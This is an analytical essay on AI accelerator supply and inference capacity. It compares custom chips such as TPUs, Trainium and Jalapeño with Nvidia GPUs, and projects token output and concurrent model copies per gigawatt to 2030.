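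Even in the reduced forecast, the area of silicon in accelerators grows by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029. Spending on accelerators grows by only 21% and 5%, so spending per unit of silicon falls by about a third each year. SemiAnalysis expects prices to fall first for HBM and then for Nvidia's chips, reducing Nvidia's margin. If it is right, much of the money cut from the forecast would have been profit for suppliers, and the world still gets most of the chips. The forecast depends on suppliers accepting lower prices, but memory makers have responded to past downturns by making fewer chips.

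So tokens per dollar probably matter more than they did in the spring, especially for companies that borrow, but the other ratios still matter. TSMC and SK Hynix still report more orders than they can fill, and a company with cash and a signed power contract faces the same wait for parts as before.

### Old sites and new demand

More efficient chips may also raise the capacity of existing data centers. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years and the lease on a large data center at 15 years or more, so one building can house at least three generations of chips. If each generation doubles tokens per joule, the third produces four times as many tokens as the first from the same grid connection. Systems that work with air cooling, such as the smaller Trainium3 system, can also go into older buildings that would need a costly refit for Rubin.

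However, refitting makes sense only when power is scarcer than chips. Suppose old chips produce 1 token per joule and new ones produce 2. Replacing the old chips with new ones adds 1 token per joule, while putting the new chips in a new site adds 2 because the old chips keep running. An operator with an empty building and too few chips should therefore leave the old ones in place. The high demand for Hopper GPUs in March suggests that many operators were in that position.

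A broader reply is that cheaper tokens attract more use, and the revenue then pays for more power plants, factories and chips. Friar makes this argument for OpenAI and calls it the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Cheaper tokens increase revenue only if use grows enough to more than offset the lower price. If the price of a token falls by a third, use has to rise by more than half.

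Dylan Patel is optimistic about that response. In July he argued, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, that computing would remain scarce because better models create valuable tasks faster than the industry can add chips. The slower revenue growth that SemiAnalysis reported four months later is some evidence against his view, though it covers only one quarter. Patel also estimated that the cost of inference at equal quality falls about 60-fold a year, and that most of the gains in recent years came from better models. Compared with that decline, a chip that gives 1.5 or 2 times as many tokens per dollar has a modest effect on how much people use AI.

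New investment also takes years to produce chips. Money spent in 2026 mostly raises the prices of parts already in short supply, and the factories it pays for open in 2028 or later. US gas-fired generation should also begin to grow faster around then. Cheaper tokens could therefore raise capacity much more in 2030 than in 2027, as long as suppliers still expect enough demand to justify finishing those factories.

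## How projections to 2030 count these chips

Forecasts of AI capacity usually start from the chips already sold. The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, which estimates sales by quarter and converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit arithmetic rate by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's Ironwood, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. This unit makes it easy to add up very different chips, but it measures arithmetic speed, and decode depends mostly on other factors.

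### What is installed and who designed it

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if chips take a quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that sales had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That estimate includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold in the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's latest figures, which is a better basis for projection. The figures don't include Rubin GPUs, because Nvidia had recognized no revenue from them by the end of July 2026. If this trend continues, sales will rise from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to about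 33 million in 2026, and cumulative sales will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026.

The shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with one correction. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own count. The ranges for 2024 reflect uncertainty about how many older Amazon chips were sold.

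| Designer | Share of compute sold, 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64–66% | 65% |
| Google (TPU) | 14–15% | 20% |
| Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia) | 5–8% | 6% |
| AMD | 11% | 5% |
| Huawei | 3–4% | 4% |

Nvidia's share barely changed, and Google took share mostly from AMD, at least by this measure. For Google and Nvidia alone, a longer comparison is possible, and TPUs made up 15% of their combined compute in 2023, 18% in 2024 and 24% in the first nine months of 2025.

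TPU sales have since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the previous quarter's compute. If worldwide sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these TPUs made up a little over a fifth of the quarter's total, about the same share as a year earlier. Without the doubling, their share might have fallen. The Broadcom figure leaves out any TPU 8i chips that Google gets through MediaTek.

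Most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. For TPUs, Epoch AI works out how much Google paid Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It puts the price of an Ironwood between $9,800 and $14,700, so the same spending could have bought 50% more chips at the low price than at the high one. The Nvidia estimates are more reliable because the company has disclosed total shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The Amazon estimates are the least reliable, judging by the size of the Trainium2 correction.

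Epoch AI tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, OpenAI's Jalapeño and Cerebras's wafers, and as of February 2026 it had not yet added Amazon's Trainium3. Nvidia now sells Groq's chips, and Epoch AI infers GPU numbers from Nvidia's revenue, so it will count Groq racks as GPUs unless it separates out the Groq revenue.

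So far these gaps are small. The million or so Jalapeños that OpenAI's 2027 plans would allow would equal 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter. But the missing chips are among the most specialized for inference, so Epoch AI's count covers the spread of TPUs and Trainium much better than that of inference-only designs.

Owning chips is also different from using them to serve models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71%. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute. The five frontier model developers with the most compute, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest ran smaller language models, ranked posts and ads, or did other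 work. A large but unknown share of the total trains models, so estimating how many tokens 20 million H100-equivalents could serve requires guessing how much of that compute is available for serving.

### Where H100-equivalents misstate serving

The table compares each chip with an H100 on three measures. Epoch AI's count uses only the first.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Memory capacity (H100 = 1) |
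|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Groq 3 | 0.6 | 45 | 0.006 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for Ironwood, but no single measure is adequate for Groq 3. A million Groq 3 chips equal 600,000 H100s in arithmetic and 45 million in bandwidth, but hold only as much data as 6,250 H100s. Counting by arithmetic leaves out the speed that customers buy the chip for, and counting by bandwidth would greatly overestimate how many users the chips could serve.

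Jalapeño falls in between. It counts as 1.7 H100s but has 4.6 times the bandwidth of one. OpenAI also designed it to run models at 4 bits, where its arithmetic rate is 6.8 times the H100's 8-bit rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defends the 8-bit standard on the grounds that 8-bit formats are now widely used and that a chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Going from 8 bits to 4 quadruples Jalapeño's speed, but it doesn't increase the speed of Ironwood or Trainium3.

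In the AgentX benchmark, a Trainium3 produced 90–104% as many tokens as a GB300, though it counts as only half as many H100-equivalents. A forecast that adds up H100-equivalents therefore underestimates the capacity of Amazon's chips relative to Nvidia's by about half on that workload.

The error can be much larger between generations of GPU. In Artificial Analysis' test with coding agents, a GB300 served about 41 times as many agents as an H200, which Epoch AI counts as one H100. Judged by arithmetic speed, the GB300 should have served 2.5 times as many. Much of that gap comes from the 72-GPU rack and the particular service targets, so neither 2.5 nor 41 is a general conversion rate. But the gap means that H100-equivalents probably understate recent growth in serving capacity, even without counting custom chips.

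Epoch AI has begun to correct for this with an index that takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data and estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Serving capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77%.

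This large gain may not repeat. Operators spent much of this period replacing eight-GPU servers with 72-GPU racks, a one-time change that removed a bottleneck. Rubin keeps the 72-GPU rack, and at ordinary speeds its lead over Blackwell is closer to twofold.

### Projections from spending, power and silicon

Published projections use different starting points, and each treats custom chips in its own way.

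**Spending.** In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips had become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI suggested a range of two to three. The range covers all kinds of chips and is in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI did not convert into tokens.

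Custom chips can change such a projection because they provide more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 imply that, per dollar, Google's sixth-generation TPU provided 5.9 times as much arithmetic as an H100, Trainium2 4.4 times as much, and GB300 2.3 times as much. Moving a fifth of a GB300 budget to those TPUs would have increased the total arithmetic by about 30%. However, the TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, while the GB300 price includes Nvidia's margin, and neither includes the data center building. A lower price also adds capacity only if factories can make the extra chips.

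BloombergNEF projects 118 gigawatts of US data-center capacity in 2030, counting a gigawatt the same whether it runs TPUs, GPUs or ordinary web servers. Converting that figure to tokens requires estimating how much of the power will go to serving AI models and how many tokens each joule will yield.

SemiAnalysis forecast in November that the area of silicon in accelerators would grow 2.8-fold over 2028 and 2029. Area is a sensible measure when wafers are scarce, but the number of tokens it yields depends on the mix of chips. A Jalapeño die and half of a GB300 have about the same area, yet the Jalapeño produced 67% more tokens in OpenAI's bulk tests.

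The spending and power projections can be checked against each other. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. If that ratio keeps improving by about a third each year, as it has since 2023, a gigawatt will hold about 3.8 million at the end of 2030. The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Its figures after 2026 are extrapolated, because Epoch AI gave its range only for that year and doubted that such growth could last.

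| Growth per year | H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 640 million | about 170 GW |
| 2.5 times | 2.0 billion | about 520 GW |
| 3 times | 4.9 billion | about 1,290 GW |

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If it kept that share and used all 118 gigawatts for AI, the world would have about 164 gigawatts, slightly less than the slowest growth in the table requires. Many of those 118 gigawatts will run other things. The recent growth of 2.5 times a year therefore can't continue to 2030 unless chips improve much faster per watt or builders add far more power than BloombergNEF expects. Forecasts that extend the chip trend can differ from forecasts based on power by a factor of three or more, even before any assumptions about custom chips.

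Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in global inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so demand may not be what limits growth. But AI labs' revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, which is a reason for some caution about extending that finding to 2030.

### Counting the same gain twice

Custom chips have been part of the growth trend in compute sales for years. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales of compute grew about 2.8-fold, or about 2.6-fold without TPUs. A forecaster who extends the 2.8-fold trend and then raises the forecast because Google is selling more TPUs counts the TPUs twice.

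Even the difference between 2.8 and 2.6 overstates what TPUs added, because without them Google would have bought other chips and TSMC would have sold the wafers and packaging to someone else.

The same mistake is possible with efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of leading AI supercomputers to 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times as much performance per chip. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 2.6 times a year, which is close to the recent growth in sales. Suppose a forecast multiplies this by another 1.3 a year because inference chips are better than GPUs. Over four years, the extra factor nearly triples the forecast (1.3⁴ = 2.9), but the trend already includes a 6.6-fold increase in performance per chip. The extra factor would be justified only if the new chips improved faster than 1.6 times a year.

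A forecaster can add any gain that the trend's unit doesn't measure. A trend in H100-equivalents measures arithmetic, so better memory bandwidth and shorter network delays count as additional gains when the result is converted into tokens. Li estimates these gains by comparing 4.6 with 2.6, but the comparison appears to cover every designer in Epoch AI's sales data, including Google and Amazon. A forecast that starts from 4.6 already includes most of what custom chips contributed, so the forecaster can add only the designers Epoch AI leaves out and any future acceleration.

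Power projections are safer in this respect, because a gigawatt has no chip efficiency built into it. But if the forecaster then converts power to tokens by assuming that tokens per joule will double every two years, based on the record of all chips, that assumption already includes the shift to custom chips, and adding the shift separately would count it twice.

### A power projection with different chips

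If half of BloombergNEF's 118 gigawatts serves AI models in 2030, at an average of one output token per joule, the fleet would produce 59 billion tokens per second. That average is rounded up from the GB300, which yields about 0.9 output tokens per joule on DeepSeek R1 in bulk service, counting its share of the rack's power. The chips and models of 2030 will be different and probably much better, so the total is a baseline for measuring the effect of a change in the chip mix rather than a forecast.

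TPUs and Trainium made up about a quarter of the compute sold in 2025 and a similar share of its rated power, so the base case gives custom accelerators 25% of the electricity. The table applies the mixed-fleet formula from the previous section to larger shares. Relative efficiency means tokens per joule compared with the GPUs on sale in the same year, at the same speed per user.

| Custom share of power in 2030 | Relative efficiency 0.8 | Relative efficiency 1.3 | Relative efficiency 2.0 |
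|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1% | +1% | +4% |
| 40% | −3% | +4% | +12% |
| 60% | −7% | +10% | +28% |

A value of 0.8 could apply if Nvidia keeps its yearly pace and custom chips arrive late, as some have, or if more of the power goes to SRAM-based systems, which do poorly in bulk service. The middle value, 1.3, is the low end of Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 once the rest of the rack is included. It may be too high, because Jalapeño will mostly compete with Rubin. The last column is an optimistic case, because no public test shows a custom chip producing twice as many tokens per joule as a GPU of the same generation in bulk service.

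The low, middle and high cases on the table's diagonal change world output by −0.6, +2.5 and +16.5 billion tokens per second. Even the high case is a smaller change than BloombergNEF's latest upward revision of 52% or the one-year gain of 77% in serving capacity per H100-equivalent that Li's figures imply. Errors about power and the general pace of improvement can easily exceed errors about whose chips are installed.

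The gain also depends on the starting share. The combined share of TPUs and Trainium rose by around five percentage points from 2024 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach about 50% in 2030 without any new push. A forecaster whose baseline already includes this rise can count only the step from 50% to 60%. With a relative efficiency of 2.0, that step adds 7%, a quarter of the 28% in the table.

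All these numbers are based on the assumption that power is the scarce input. If HBM is scarcer, the values in the middle column fall to roughly zero, because Jalapeño does not clearly outperform the GB300 per stack of memory in bulk service.

The table also doesn't show what happens at high speeds, where specialized chips have their largest advantage. Suppose a tenth of the power serves customers who insist on very fast answers, and that GPUs produce 0.05 tokens per joule for them and one token per joule for everyone else. Replacing the GPUs that serve those customers with chips that are ten times as efficient at that speed raises the fleet's average from 0.905 to 0.95 tokens per joule. Total output rises by only 5%, though the customers who want fast answers get ten times as many tokens.

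### From tokens to AI copies

One way to make speed visible is to count how many copies of a model can work at once:

copies = total tokens per second at a given speed ÷ tokens per second for each copy

Total output falls as each copy runs faster, so the number of copies falls by a larger factor than the speed rises. The example chip from the first section draws one kilowatt, so a gigawatt would power a million of these chips. They could run 122 million copies at 42 tokens per second, 64 million at 60, or 8 million at 103. At the top speed of 113, each chip would run one copy, for a million in all. Going from 42 to 113 tokens per second makes each copy 2.7 times as fast but cuts the number of copies by more than 99%.

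Artificial Analysis' count of agents per megawatt is the closest thing to a measured conversion from power to serving capacity. The test runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NVIDIA gives the two target speeds as 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* divides the number of agents by the power measured at the processor and its HBM, which leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. On that basis, the GB300 served 61,400 agents per megawatt. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, which includes its share of the rack's power, the figure falls to about 29,000 agents per megawatt, or 29 million per gigawatt, before cooling.

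At the other extreme, a megawatt of Cerebras' wafer-based CS-3 systems can serve 256 requests at once on the same model, by the earlier estimate.

| One gigawatt running DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copies at once | Tokens/s for each copy | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks, from the agent test | 29 million | 20 (assumed) | about 580 million |
| Cerebras CS-3, estimated | 256,000 | 750 (assumed) | about 190 million |

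The wafers would run less than 1% as many copies as the GPUs, but each copy would generate tokens about 37 times as fast. This comparison is rough because the published GB300 figure may refer to the faster target, and agents in the test spend part of their time waiting for tools, which lowers the GPUs' actual token output. The Cerebras row also leaves out prefill, which would reduce its numbers or require other chips.

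A projection of "29 million AI workers" per gigawatt is therefore incomplete without a speed, as is a projection of a quarter of a million. If the task is sorting a huge archive, the 29 million slow copies would process about three times as much text in a day as the quarter of a million fast ones. If the task is a proof or a program in which each step depends on the one before, one fast copy could do in an hour what takes a slow copy a day and a half, and adding more slow copies may not help much.

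The choice of chip can also change the number of copies that run at a fixed speed. Based on OpenAI's tests on DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding, a gigawatt of rated GB300 power would run about 78,000 copies at 169 tokens per second, while a gigawatt of Jalapeños would run about 8 million. Speculative decoding would close much of that gap, as would Rubin. Still, a forecast that assumes millions of fast copies is more sensitive to the spread of specialized chips than a forecast of total tokens is.
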